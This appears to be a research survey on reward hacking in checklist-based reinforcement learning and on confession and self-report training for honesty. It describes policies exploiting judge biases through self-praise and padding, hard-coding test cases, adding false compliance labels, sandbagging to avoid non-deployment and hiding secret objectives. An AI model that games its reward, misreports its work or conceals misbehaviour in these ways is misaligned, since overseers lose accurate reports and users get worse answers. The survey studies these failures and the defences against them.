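In ordinary training, a judge has several biases at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality. It is therefore hard to tell which bias a policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with CHERRL, a test environment that plants one known bias in the reward:

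training reward = checklist score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The checklist score without the bonus is the reference. This score also comes from a model judge, so it lacks the planted bias but may have others.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and on medical prompts, with one of four biases in each run. The biases favoured particular words or phrases, warm closing remarks, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed structure. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers say it starts at the training step where the bonus has clearly raised the average reward and the favoured feature has become common among the highest-scoring answers. The table gives that step and the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

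| Planted bias | Start, instruction prompts | IFBench score | Start, medical prompts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Words or phrases | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Closing remarks | No hacking | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Fixed structure | Step 301 | 27.3 | No hacking | – |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Self-praise appeared last and did the most damage, leaving the model well below both scores.

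When a policy starts to exploit a feature seems to depend on how often that feature initially occurs in good answers. During the first 60 steps, self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, with odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57. The features that policies exploited earliest were about equally common in both, with odds ratios from 0.91 to 1.09. GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a useless phrase that happens to occur in good ones can become more common too.

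Once hacking had started, it spread faster when the feature was easier for the model to produce. In five runs, the share of answers with the feature grew by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The fixed structure spread much more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the fixed structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

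The order in which policies found the biases stayed the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but six runs of one small model are limited evidence. Even the smallest bonus is large for a score that normally lies between 0 and 1. CHERRL shows how a policy finds and exploits a bias, but it can't show how often ordinary judges have one worth exploiting.

Scores on general benchmarks don't always fall when a policy learns to exploit a checklist. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares whole answers, the policy that had learned self-praise from instruction prompts scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may also reward some of the features the policy learned in training.

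They also tested whether a monitor could find the start of hacking from the training logs, without seeing the reference score or knowing the planted bias. Their best agent, which could search the logs and run its own analyses, detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which judged a fixed sample of answers from each step in isolation, missed hacking in three of the six runs. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer, so a monitor has to compare early and late answers to notice that nearly all the late ones have one.

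### When the list leaves something out

For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
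| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the comparison without checklists, the prompt asked the panel to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. A reader who cares more about completeness might choose differently, and the researchers checked the panel against human experts only on single items, not on whole answers. But the loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

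The disagreement was also smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the panel without lists still favoured the untrained model, but in only 57% of the 718 comparisons without a tie.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to the kinds of criteria in the checklists. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false statement. When a model sorted 12,956 items from the 500 lists, presence-based items accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence-based items for 8.6%. The imbalance makes sense, because whoever writes a list can name the facts that belong in an answer but can't foresee every way of getting it wrong.

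Suppose a checklist has nine items that each check whether the answer includes something and one that forbids incorrect statements, all with equal weights. A short, accurate answer that includes four of the nine things scores 0.5. A long answer that includes seven but makes a mistake scores 0.7. After the first mistake, further mistakes don't lower the score, so the policy can raise its score by adding anything that might match another item.

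The trained policy's answers fit this account. They grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The weighted share of presence-based criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and for safety disclaimers it rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of absence-based criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims, including more incorrect ones. The proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from the larger number of claims.

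These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by retraining the policy on lists with more absence-based items. The weighted sum may also be part of the cause, because points from easy items can offset a serious fault.

List failure and judge failure can also add up. In medicine, the overall rating without lists fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Using the strong judge prevented much of this decline, but the trained policy did not win most of the comparisons without lists in any of the four runs.

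### A warning signal that needs no judge

Tracking the exploitation rate takes a lot of computation because three leading models have to grade every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes less, the self-internalization gap. It is measured on answers written with the checklist in view, and equals the policy's average log-probability per token without the checklist minus the average with it. If the average is −1.4 without the checklist and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap closes towards zero as the policy learns to write as if it had the checklist. If the policy is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead, training no longer pushes it towards those answers, so the gap should stop closing.

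With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, then levelled off or widened, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.91 or more.

In the weak-judge runs, the answers written with the list didn't get worse, so a decline in their quality didn't make the signal misleading. In medicine, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. Increasing length doesn't explain the pattern either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

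Stopping early had a modest practical benefit. The researchers report that, across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap gave up at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest.

The gap also can't show where the list fails, because it only measures how close the policy has come to the answers it would write for the list. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, including in the medical run, where the panel, judging without the lists, preferred the untrained model.

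## Which changes make a checklist harder to exploit?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that compensation, in which easy items make up for a missed essential one, causes much of the damage in training on checklists, and proposes a different way to combine the verdicts. In one example, a user writes only "My baby has a fever". The policy trained on medical checklists replies with 10,890 characters and fails both criteria that physicians wrote for the case, one of which requires an emergency referral that the surrounding text doesn't obscure.

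In a weighted sum, the credit for an item doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can add as much to the score as the right decision about whether a patient needs emergency care. Most models can already write the reminder, but a small model often lacks the clinical reasoning needed for the decision, so the reminder is the easier way to raise the score.

The researchers measured this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming something from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of deleting the recommendation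 and adding the test are no bigger than noise.

### Items that count only together

The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five bundles. An answer earns a bundle's weight only if it meets every item in it:

R = [W₁Q₁ + … + W_K Q_K] / (W₁ + … + W_K)

Here Wₖ is the total weight of the items in bundle k, and Qₖ is the product of their verdicts, which is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. For items with negative weights, the answer earns credit by avoiding the fault, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' rule.

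Suppose the five leap-year items have equal weights, items 1 to 3 form a bundle, and items 4 and 5 stand alone. Answer A special-cases the inputs and loses credit for the whole bundle, so its score falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Answer B fails only item 5 and stays at 0.8. If answers C and D meet only items 2 and 5, they score 0.2 each. The mean is then 0.4, which gives A an advantage of 0 and B an advantage of +1.63. Under the plain sum, both would have an advantage of +1, so bundling stops GRPO from reinforcing the hard-coded line in this case.

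Bundling also changes how much each item is worth to the policy. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets item i. If these probabilities are independent, the gain from raising one of them is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = [Wₖ / (W₁ + … + W_K)] × (the product of pⱼ over the other items in the bundle)

With a plain sum, a policy that becomes 10 percentage points more likely to pass the tests gains 0.02 in expected reward. With the bundle, the gain also depends on how often the policy satisfies items 2 and 3. If it never touches the test files, the gain is 0.006 when 10% of its answers avoid special-casing and 0.054 when 90% do. In reality the items aren't independent, because special-casing is one way to pass the tests. An answer that passes them that way gets no reward from the bundle.

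Bundling alone can't penalise a fault that no item mentions. ProRubric therefore ends each bundle's description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the bundle's credit whatever else the answer contains. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, a model merged 32 items into four bundles. The bundle about recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. In the editing test, adding an unnecessary high-risk medical test lowered an answer's score by 5.8 points under ProRubric, and by 1.4 when the researchers bundled the original items without failure clauses.

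Before training, a language model rewrites each ProRubric bundle as a paragraph. The judge then gives one verdict per paragraph, so in practice ProRubric doesn't multiply any verdicts. The method therefore changes the wording of the checklist as well as the arithmetic.

### What bundling achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and the scores for trained policies are averages over three runs.

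| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original items in bundles | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with a single bundle | 33.5 | 36.9 |

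Ordinary checklist training raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. ProRubric did better on both measures, though its appropriateness was 17 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric's reward still adds up credit from different bundles, so adding material can still raise the score. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 with the weighted sum.

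Strict bundles don't seem to be necessary in medicine. Implicit aggregation, which gives the whole list a single score and worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did as well as ProRubric. The more successful rewards all avoid scoring each item alone and adding up the results. A single bundle restored as much appropriateness as several, but about two-thirds of the time every answer to a prompt got the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from in those cases.

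Answer length explains little of the drop in appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one point. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but limited coverage to 28.4, so the policy had learned little.

The size of the loss depends on the judge. It was 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when the judge came from the same family as the training judge. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the policies in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but scored bundles of the original items slightly above ProRubric, at 22.4 against 20.3. The evidence is therefore stronger for bundling than for rewriting the bundles.

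The researchers also compared four subjects, using general criteria such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing was the only area without a fall when the weighted sum was used, and the researchers don't know why. Adding relevant but unrequested content also raised the reward from the writing checklists by 18.9 points.

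The fall in science partly reflects a preference for focused answers. When the judges compared answers without a checklist and had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the trained policy, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose the untrained model 90% of the time. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed these qualities differently. ProRubric also did worse when breadth was the aim, scoring 61.1 on ResearchQA against 62.9 for the weighted sum, although its average over seven benchmarks was 1.3 points higher.

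### Aggregation or missing items?

Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal and attributed it to what the checklists leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to aggregation. Its cleanest evidence is that bundling the original items, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that ordinary training lost.

But the same paper has equally good evidence that adding a missing item helps. The researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as bundling did. With ProRubric, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1 without reducing coverage.

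This comparison is biased towards the missing-item explanation because the new item covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, which is why the researchers leave the item out of their method. But ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements, so its full gain isn't evidence about aggregation alone. The two explanations are compatible, because most items reward an answer for including something and a sum gives credit for each inclusion separately. Even with both changes, appropriateness stayed 11 points below the untrained model's.

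In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the items seems to matter more. The items there require derivation steps, so a policy can't satisfy them just by naming a topic.

The amount of optimisation matters too. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned the model on answers from a public dataset, using a checklist to pick the highest-scoring answer from each set of six. This raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on HealthBench. Using a checklist once to select answers therefore did better here than training against one for 300 steps, though the source of the answers may also have helped. However, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, where ProRubric gained about 7.

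### Dropping items at random

ProRubric's checklist stays the same throughout training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a fixed list gives the policy a stable target. If opening with a bulleted summary satisfies the item "well organised", for example, the policy earns that credit on every prompt that has the item, at every step. Their method changes which items count:

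1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge checks each one against the full list.
2. A program drops a random share of the items but always keeps at least three.
3. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining items that the answer meets, and GRPO updates the policy as usual.
4. The program makes a new random selection at the next step.

GRPO compares the answers to a prompt with one another, so they all share the same selection. The method needs no extra calls to the judge. Tests always use the full list.

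If the program drops each item with probability f, an answer's lead or deficit is multiplied by 1 − f on average. GRPO largely cancels this shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation. Dropout therefore works mainly by adding noise, which is greatest for an answer whose lead comes from one heavily weighted item. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single item.

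Randomly dropping items doesn't prevent compensation. Suppose the program drops two of the five leap-year items at each step. Answer A gets full marks the 40% of the time that item 3 is dropped, and two-thirds otherwise. Its average score is still 0.8, the same as B's. Developers could always keep items such as item 3, an option the researchers mention but didn't test.

To look for reward hacking, two judges graded the same answers to prompts outside the training set every 20 steps: GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness would not explain this divergence, because the scores would still have risen and fallen together.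 However, a bias that grows as the policy's style changes could explain it.

The table shows Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Benchmark | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
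| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Peak scores during training were similar with and without dropout, but scores declined less afterwards with dropout. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the checklist items dropped. Dropout also reduced the share of items that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5%. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

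Almost every result comes from a single run, and the medical gains may be partly chance. A second run of Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with 50% dropout averaged 23.1, down from 26.2 in the first run and about the same as without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points on ResearchQA with the largest policy are more convincing.

The recommendation to drop 30% to 50% of the items rests partly on a test of five rates with the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts. Sonnet's average was 28.2 without dropout, 28.7 at 20%, 29.2 at 30%, 28.5 at 40%, 30.1 at 50% and 27.7 at 60%. The amount of noise can't explain the poor result at 60%, because it is proportional to f(1 − f), which is 0.24 at 60% and peaks at 0.25 at 50%. The researchers suspect that 60% dropout leaves too few items to cover everything that makes an answer good. With one run at each rate, the exact optimum is uncertain.

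Checklists often contain near-duplicates, which weaken dropout. One medical list has an item that links an injury to ligament laxity and another that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Dropping each item independently at a rate of 50% removes both only about a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and drops them together, which removes both about half the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropping across the six combinations of model and subject. But the largest gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs, and in the earlier pair of runs Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

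The researchers also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to items on which the answers differ. It averaged 27.0, below the ordinary checklist, and received the most undeserved credit. The result comes from one run of a simplified version, but it is a reason to check whether similar methods, such as DIVA, get worse late in training.

### Adding items during training

Dropout only selects from existing items, so it can't add a missing one. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds items during training by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. If a policy began to hard-code test cases, comparing its answer with a proper fix could produce an item like item 3. EvoRubrics trains a checklist-writing model alongside the policy. Shan and Shao classify DR Tulu, an agent trained with GRPO, as changing both its criteria and how it combines them.

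Updating the list keeps the policy from optimizing against fixed criteria and can close gaps that nobody foresaw. But Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops between the policy and the list, gradual drift in the criteria, and dependence on the model that evaluates the answers. For example, if that model wrongly rates longer answers as better, it may add items that reward length. The policy may then write longer answers, which may lead the model to add more such items.

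A changing list also makes progress harder to measure, because a score of 0.8 late in training may reflect a stricter or more lenient list than the same score earlier. Developers therefore need a reference score based on a fixed standard.

### Attacking the checklist before training

A list that changes in response to the policy can correct a fault only after the policy has shown it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead look for weaknesses before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, works on one prompt's checklist at a time:

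1. A model writes an initial checklist from the prompt.
2. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to pass every item while failing the task, and states what is wrong with it.
3. A separate judge checks the answer against the list. If it passes every item, a quality judge, which doesn't see the list, decides whether the stated fault is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repair model revises the list. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails an item and a reviewer finds that the valid items are intact.
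5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The initial checklist checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the continent. For the leap-year bug, an attacker could submit answer A's hard-coded function. If the list lacked item 3, the repair could add it or require the right result for a year outside the tests.

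The researchers tested the lists by using them to pick the better of two answers in nine sets of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the lists in the table, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

| How the checklist was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible faults | 71.7% |
| Revised using answers that passed the list, with no deliberate faults | 72.8% |
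| Refined with the method from *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Writing a bad answer and confirming that it passed the checklist helped much more than describing possible faults. A concrete answer can be used to test the repair. This fits the finding by Asgari and colleagues that asking a model to review a checklist can make the checklist worse. RubricArmor's checklists were also hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 items on one group of comparisons, up from 4.36.

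The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user prompts. RubricArmor's lists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 15.6 to 24.3 with RubricArmor's lists and to 22.8 with lists refined by the *Chasing the Tail* method. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-4B, which scored 42.4 with RubricArmor and 42.2 with the next best lists.

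These results are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Yang and colleagues report benchmark scores for the trained policies but don't track both a training score and a reference score during the run, so we can't tell whether the policies resist over-optimisation for longer. The same underlying model also serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a fault it can't detect will probably survive every round.

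### Costs and combinations

The remedies deal with different weaknesses, and each leaves some of the others in place.

| Remedy | What it mainly addresses | What it leaves | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Undeserved credit | Missing items, compensation | More expensive judging throughout training |
| ProRubric | Compensation within a bundle | Compensation between bundles | Rewriting each list once |
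| Rubric Dropout | A fixed target | Missing items, compensation | No extra judge calls |
| Updating the list during training | Missing items, a fixed target | Drift and dependence on the evaluator | New comparisons during training |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague items | Compensation, errors by the training judge | Several rounds of model calls per list |

Programs can check some items, such as the first two in the leap-year example, without a model judge. The main experiments on ProRubric, Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor use model judges for every item, so they don't show how much program checks would add.

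Researchers have tested only a few combinations of these changes. ProRubric worked better with the extra item on appropriateness, and also with a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum with the same penalty. The policy kept most of its appropriateness but lost some coverage.

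Yang and colleagues describe RubricArmor as complementary to Rubric Dropout and to lists that change during training, but they didn't test it with either. Combining these methods may need some redesign, because Rubric Dropout always keeps at least three items. It could remove only one or two items from a typical RubricArmor list, and none from a ProRubric list with three bundles. RubricArmor and ProRubric look easier to combine, because a developer could repair a list with RubricArmor and then bundle its items with ProRubric.

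## Can a model's report on its own compliance be trusted?

The remedies so far are meant to stop answers from earning credit they don't deserve. OpenAI has tested a different use of a checklist, in which the model fills one in after answering and earns a separate reward for doing so honestly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) calls the completed report a "confession".

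### How a confession works

The model first answers the user as usual. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer, then asks for a report with three parts:

1. The explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied.
2. A verdict on whether the answer satisfied each one, with reasons.
3. Any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

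A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This score doesn't affect the answer's reward, so a model that cheated and says so is rewarded for the admission and keeps whatever reward the answer earned. The training doesn't need labels showing which answers complied.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" after its opening sentence, which has 11 words, but in its confession it marks the requirement as not met. Such labels can fool a judge, just as the claims of compliance that some policies add to their answers can.

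### The incentives for answer A

Answer A to the leap-year bug handles two dates as special cases, so an honest report marks item 3 as not met. The table compares two ways of rewarding that report. In the first, the answer's reward is the share of items that the model itself marks as met. In the second, an outside judge sets the answer's reward, and the report's reward is the share of its verdicts that the judge accepts. The second method simplifies OpenAI's confession reward, which also covers completeness and uncertainties.

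| Report on item 3 | Answer's reward, set by the model's own verdicts | Answer's reward, with a confession | Confession's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not met (true) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Met (false) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 if the judge notices, otherwise 1.0 |

A false report raises the model's reward by 0.2 when the model's verdicts set the answer's reward, but in a confession it adds nothing and could lower the reward by 0.2.

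The judge might also reject a true admission. Let q be the probability that it detects the false verdict and e the probability that it rejects the true one. The expected reward is then 1 − 0.2q for the false report and 1 − 0.2e for the honest one, so the honest report does better whenever e is smaller than q. If q is 0.3 and e is 0.05, the expected rewards are 0.94 for the false report and 0.99 for the honest one. Honesty can therefore be the better strategy even if the judge is bad at finding the hard-coded line, as long as it usually recognises the line when the report quotes it.

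Answer A's own reward is 0.8 either way, so GRPO reinforces the hard-coded line as strongly as before. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

Even if the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the same model parameters produce both, so training one could change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by storing an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

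### What OpenAI found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it had broken instructions, then gave it stress tests that were unlike its training tasks and designed to provoke hacking, scheming, hallucination and violations of instructions. On average across the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. Most of these failures to confess came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without written reasoning.

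The 4.4% figure is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model concealed or missed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about one in 18 if the model broke instructions in 80% of cases, and more than one in five if it broke them in 20%.

The average also hides differences between tests. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a newer version of the training in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to mark an objective as failed instead of just expressing uncertainty. But confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid being kept from deployment.

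In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool it with false labels like the "(12)" above, so the judge got worse at spotting failed answers. Yet the confessions, which the same judge rewarded, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

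This is the best evidence for separate rewards, but the researchers didn't repeat the run without rewarding confessions. A model that learns a trick might become better at describing it anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the "path of least resistance". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a hack, so hacking earns more reward on average. After hacking, the model can confess honestly or falsely. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but in an honest one the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge only has to check that claim. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more reward on average than a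 false one.

The argument is convincing for a hard-coded date, which anyone can check once it has been pointed out, but it is weaker for subtle faults. Suppose the judge notices a subtle fault only 0.1% of the time (q) but misunderstands a true explanation of it 5% of the time (e). Concealment then gets more reward, because e is larger than q. The model could also report a few trivial problems and leave out the serious one. A judge that missed the serious problem might give this report full marks for completeness.

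A developer can change these odds by giving the judge more computing time than the policy, or by offering the model a large bonus for the most serious fault it accurately confesses. The developer can also build tasks with known opportunities to cheat, so that the judge can recognise a true confession to something it would otherwise miss. This relies on the model behaving the same way in ordinary tasks, and it may not if it can recognise the artificial ones.

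A model could learn to report either the truth or whatever the judge will believe. Both policies get the same reward when the judge is right, but the second gets more when the judge is wrong. In practice, a model rarely knows exactly what the judge will notice, which favours honesty. This protection weakens as models get better at predicting their judges, so good results with GPT-5 Thinking and crude hacks may not hold for a much more capable model.

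### Did the training make the model more honest?

Training GPT-5 Thinking to confess may have made its confessions more thorough without changing its willingness to tell the truth. Before this training, the model already confessed fairly well, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its failures. The tests tempted the model to misbehave, but they weren't designed to make it lie about it afterwards.

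A different judge scored the stress tests and looked for the particular misbehaviour in each one, so the model didn't simply learn what the training judge rewarded. But the training judge seemed to score longer confessions higher, and a longer confession contains more statements that could count as an admission. On some tests, the trained model also became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done. A clearer test of honesty would start with a model that lies in its confessions and measure whether training stops it.

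In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested models that lie. Training on self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike the training data. In three of these settings, the researchers had trained the models to lie. They also tried training models to be honest in a special section of the output, similar to OpenAI's separate confession. This worked no better than training the models to be more honest in general and then asking them to use the special section.

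### Learning to admit simple mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gives a wrong answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They call this method self-report fine-tuning.

In longer tasks, the model's instructions told it to pursue a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and to keep that objective confidential. The model was then questioned, and its admissions were measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true. The untrained model always denied having a secret objective and scored 0, while the trained one scored 0.98. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's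 details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none.

As with confessions, the training changed what the model reported, but the model still carried out its secret objectives about as often as before. The F1 score also measures whether the model admitted it had been given an objective, even one it failed to achieve, so it isn't quite a measure of honesty about the model's actions.

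Some of the admissions may reflect disobedience. To confess, the model had to ignore an instruction to stay silent, and training had made it less likely to follow system instructions when they conflicted with user requests. It followed them 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop contributed to the result but probably wasn't the main cause.

The method works only if the model is also trained to give wrong answers. When it was trained only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its secret objectives. The untrained model already admitted simple mistakes 99% of the time, so training on admissions alone had little dishonesty to correct. Training it to give wrong answers created some dishonesty for the admissions to counteract.

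The training made the model less accurate on factual questions. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the original trained model on questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. It got 43% wrong, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1 when asked again. Li and colleagues had found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks when the model reasoned step by step, so the loss may be greatest when it answers short factual questions directly.

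Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid this damage by training on mistakes that the model already made. The error rate was only 11%, but much of the honesty was lost too. In one test, the researchers presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own and told it to hide any mistake. The model's confession rate was 48 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones after training on supplied wrong answers, but only 5 points higher after training on its own mistakes.

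One possible explanation is that the model treats its mistakes as correct, so training it to admit them doesn't teach it to reveal hidden information. But training on weakly held mistakes worked no better than training on strongly held ones. The experiments used a single model and mostly one run per method. For now, self-report fine-tuning seems better suited to a copy used for auditing than to the model that serves users. Li and colleagues found that such a copy could be used to question the original model's work, though it recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with a decoy objective.

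### What counts as a lie

All these tests need models that know the truth and say something else. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows that models trained to lie often don't meet this requirement. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the phrase without believing anything about it. In either case, a false report is not evidence of dishonesty, and a corrected one is not evidence that honesty training works. A paper co-written by Marks and Nanda (2026) instead uses Chinese open-weight models, which often say false things about censored subjects but occasionally answer correctly.

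A confession can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests whether models confess to 14 hidden quirks that researchers planted. Confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. One control model, trained from a harmless source, still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals that nobody had given it. Developers therefore need to check confessions against what the model did and count false admissions as well as missed violations.

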